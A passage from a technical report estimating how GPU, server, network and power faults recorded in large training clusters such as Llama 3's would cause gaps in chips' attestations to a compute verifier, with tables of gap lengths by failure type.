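"Faulty GPU" could mean a GPU that fell off the bus, one with defective arithmetic units, or several other things. Two later papers give some indication of which. Salpekar and colleagues call the former top cause "Faulty GPU Compute", and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes the row as including NVLink errors. Many GPUs with either kind of fault could sign attestations until an operator reset or removed them. But neither paper breaks down the 148 cases, so "unknown" is the safest entry.

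Four rows, which together account for nine interruptions, change under designs B and C. If a CPU, system memory or SSD fault only crashes the operating system, it may cause no gap under either design. The IO expansion board presumably connects the GPUs to the rest of the server, so it belongs in this group only if the GPUs' power and management wiring bypass it. To repair any of these four parts, technicians would probably have to shut the server down, which would cause a gap under every design.

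Some of the 148 faulty GPUs might also change category, because a GPU that has lost only its PCIe link might still be able to sign. The more complicated designs would therefore make a difference in between nine and 157 of the 419 interruptions. Design C has another advantage if reports share the training network, because reports held up by the 42 network faults would arrive late instead of never.

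### How many reports would go missing

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate in the Llama 3 record at one per 50,000 GPU-hours, including software bugs and broken switches. Counting only the 308 interruptions in the server and GPU groups gives one per 69,000 GPU-hours, or about six a day in a 16,384-GPU cluster.

If each GPU fault stopped attestations from one chip and each server fault stopped them from eight, the 308 interruptions would have caused 630 gaps in individual chips' attestations over 54 days, or about 12 a day. If the operator had rebooted the server after every GPU fault, there would have been 2,464 gaps, or about 46 a day.

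The length of each gap makes a much bigger difference. Reporting every ten minutes, the cluster's chips should have sent about 127 million reports over the 54 days. With 20-minute gaps, they would have missed between 1,260 and 4,928 reports, at most 0.004%. With three-day gaps, they would have missed between about 272,000 and 1.06 million, at most 0.84%. The true number is probably in between, because most chips would return after a reset or reboot and a few would wait days for repair.

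### The other records sorted the same way

Sorting the 32,000-GPU job by the same rules gives:

| Expected effect under design A | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| No gap from the fault itself | 111 (26.5%) | 182 (26.8%) |
| Whole server | 46 (11.0%) | 153 (22.6%) |
| GPU fault | 262 (62.5%) | 214 (31.6%) |
| Mixed or unknown cause | none | 129 (19.0%) |

The share with no expected gap is almost the same, but the causes differ. Communication timeouts rose from 1.7% to 9.0%, while software bugs fell from 12.9% to 7.1%. The whole-server share doubled, partly because the newer table has separate rows for kernel faults (39) and system reboots (38). Meta may have put similar events under other headings in 2024. Another 122 interruptions are listed under "PCIe devices", which combines SSDs with GPUs, so they can't be divided between the two groups.

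In ByteDance's 2023 data, about 33.5% of faults should leave no gap when they occur. These include PCIe links that slow down without failing. Deng and colleagues describe one that dropped from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second and slowed a 128-machine job for 40 minutes. A report of a few kilobytes would still cross such a link almost instantly. Memory errors, lost GPUs and NVLink errors make up another 42.6% of faults.

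The remaining 24% are unclear. They include "machine unreachable", which usually meant that the remote-login or virtual-machine service had failed. If only remote login fails, the server can still send reports.

Of Lablup's 17 failures, three should have stopped a chip's attestations immediately: two GPUs that fell off the bus and one GSP timeout. Five NVLink errors should have caused a gap at the reset, while two contained memory errors may not have needed an immediate reset. Two more failures were unreachable servers. The other five, such as slow performance, probably caused no gap at first.

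### Gap by failure type

The summary below assumes design A, eight-GPU servers and a separate management network. The gap lengths are rough because they come from the published cases and worked examples for each failure type.

| Failure type | Link broken | Chips silenced | Likely length | Pattern of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software crash, freeze or storage failure | none | none | none | no gap |
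| Slow server or silent corruption | none | none until removal | none until removal | depends on the repair |
| GPU memory error | signing, during the reset | 1, or 8 after a reboot | minutes | same identity, unless the GPU needs replacing |
| GSP fault | signing | 1, then 8 if the server reboots | minutes to an hour, 23 hours in one case | same identity |
| GPU off the bus | path out of the GPU | 1, then 8 at the reboot | under an hour, or days if a reboot fails | seven together, the eighth with them, later or never |
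| Server crash or reboot | operating system | 8 | 4 to 50 minutes | all within one interval |
| Firmware update | driver, then power | 8 per server, in batches | about 2 hours | batch by batch, with new measurements |
| Training network fault | none | none, or 8 while a card is replaced | length of the repair | together |
| Management switch failure | network | 16 to thousands | probably hours | together |
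| Loss of the site's internet link | network | all at the site | hours | together |
| Verification service outage | verifier | all that report only through it | minutes to a day | together |
| Power failure | power | 8 to a whole site | minutes to hours, days for a few | often in batches |
| Cooling failure | power, once chips or racks shut down | scattered chips, then whole racks | hours to days | staggered |

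A memory repair can also lead to failed attestations rather than a gap, as NVIDIA warns in its advisory on Hopper GPUs.

### What interruption records leave out

These records include a fault only if it disturbed a training job. A chip in an idle or spare server can fail without interrupting a job, but a verifier would still notice the failure within one interval. At Lablup, one GPU remapped 254 rows of memory over about 55 days without logging an Xid code, and staff replaced it because the server stopped recognising it. Cui and colleagues avoided part of this problem on Delta by reading the system logs of every server, whether or not it was running a job. But one uncontained memory error there lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

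Many chips could be outside the job. Cui and colleagues project that a large cluster would need 5–20% more servers to cover GPU failures, or roughly 800 to 3,300 spare chips for a 2,048-server job. Epoch AI estimates a far smaller reserve of 480 servers for a million GPUs, or under 0.4%, assuming that replacing a failed server takes a day. If an agreement covers every chip at a site, the verifier would have to count gaps among the spares too.

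Similarly, none of the four records has a category for faults in the management network, because training can often continue despite them. But one failed management switch could interrupt attestations from more chips in an afternoon than Llama 3's GPU faults did in weeks.

Repair times are also largely missing. The Llama 3 table gives only causes. Lablup gives the time until training resumed, with a median of 1.9 hours for the four recoveries by automatic retry and 3.3 hours for the 17 manual ones. Some manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because failures happened at night or on weekends. These figures don't show how long the faulty chip would have been unable to send attestations. In one case, staff replaced failed hardware but didn't renew the GPU software licences, so the servers couldn't join the job and automatic retries failed for hours. The GPUs in the waiting servers could presumably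 have sent attestations during that time.

Repeated failures also don't necessarily mean a long gap. One Lablup job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed to restart 30 times in a row. Most of the cluster's failed retries came from software or network problems, so those 30 failures may have caused no gap. A single interruption, however, can precede a very long one. Li and colleagues note that many of the hardware failures in IBM's clusters needed a repair by the vendor.

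Interruption records also omit healthy chips that stop reporting while something else is repaired. If Meta had rebooted the server after each of the 262 GPU faults, 1,834 healthy GPUs in those servers would also have stopped reporting, but the table would be the same. ByteDance removes whole groups of suspect machines, so more chips would stop reporting if the operator then switched those machines off.

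Newer training methods will probably make interruption counts less useful, because they can reduce the number of interruptions even if just as many chips fail. Salpekar and colleagues designed their method so that a failed server stops only one replica, a group of thousands of GPUs, while the other replicas keep training. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks of asynchronous reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs. In such a system, some GPUs generate practice attempts while others update the model, so losing a GPU that generates attempts needn't stop the run. To predict gaps, a verifier would need a log for each chip that records every reset, power loss, driver unload and removal from the server.
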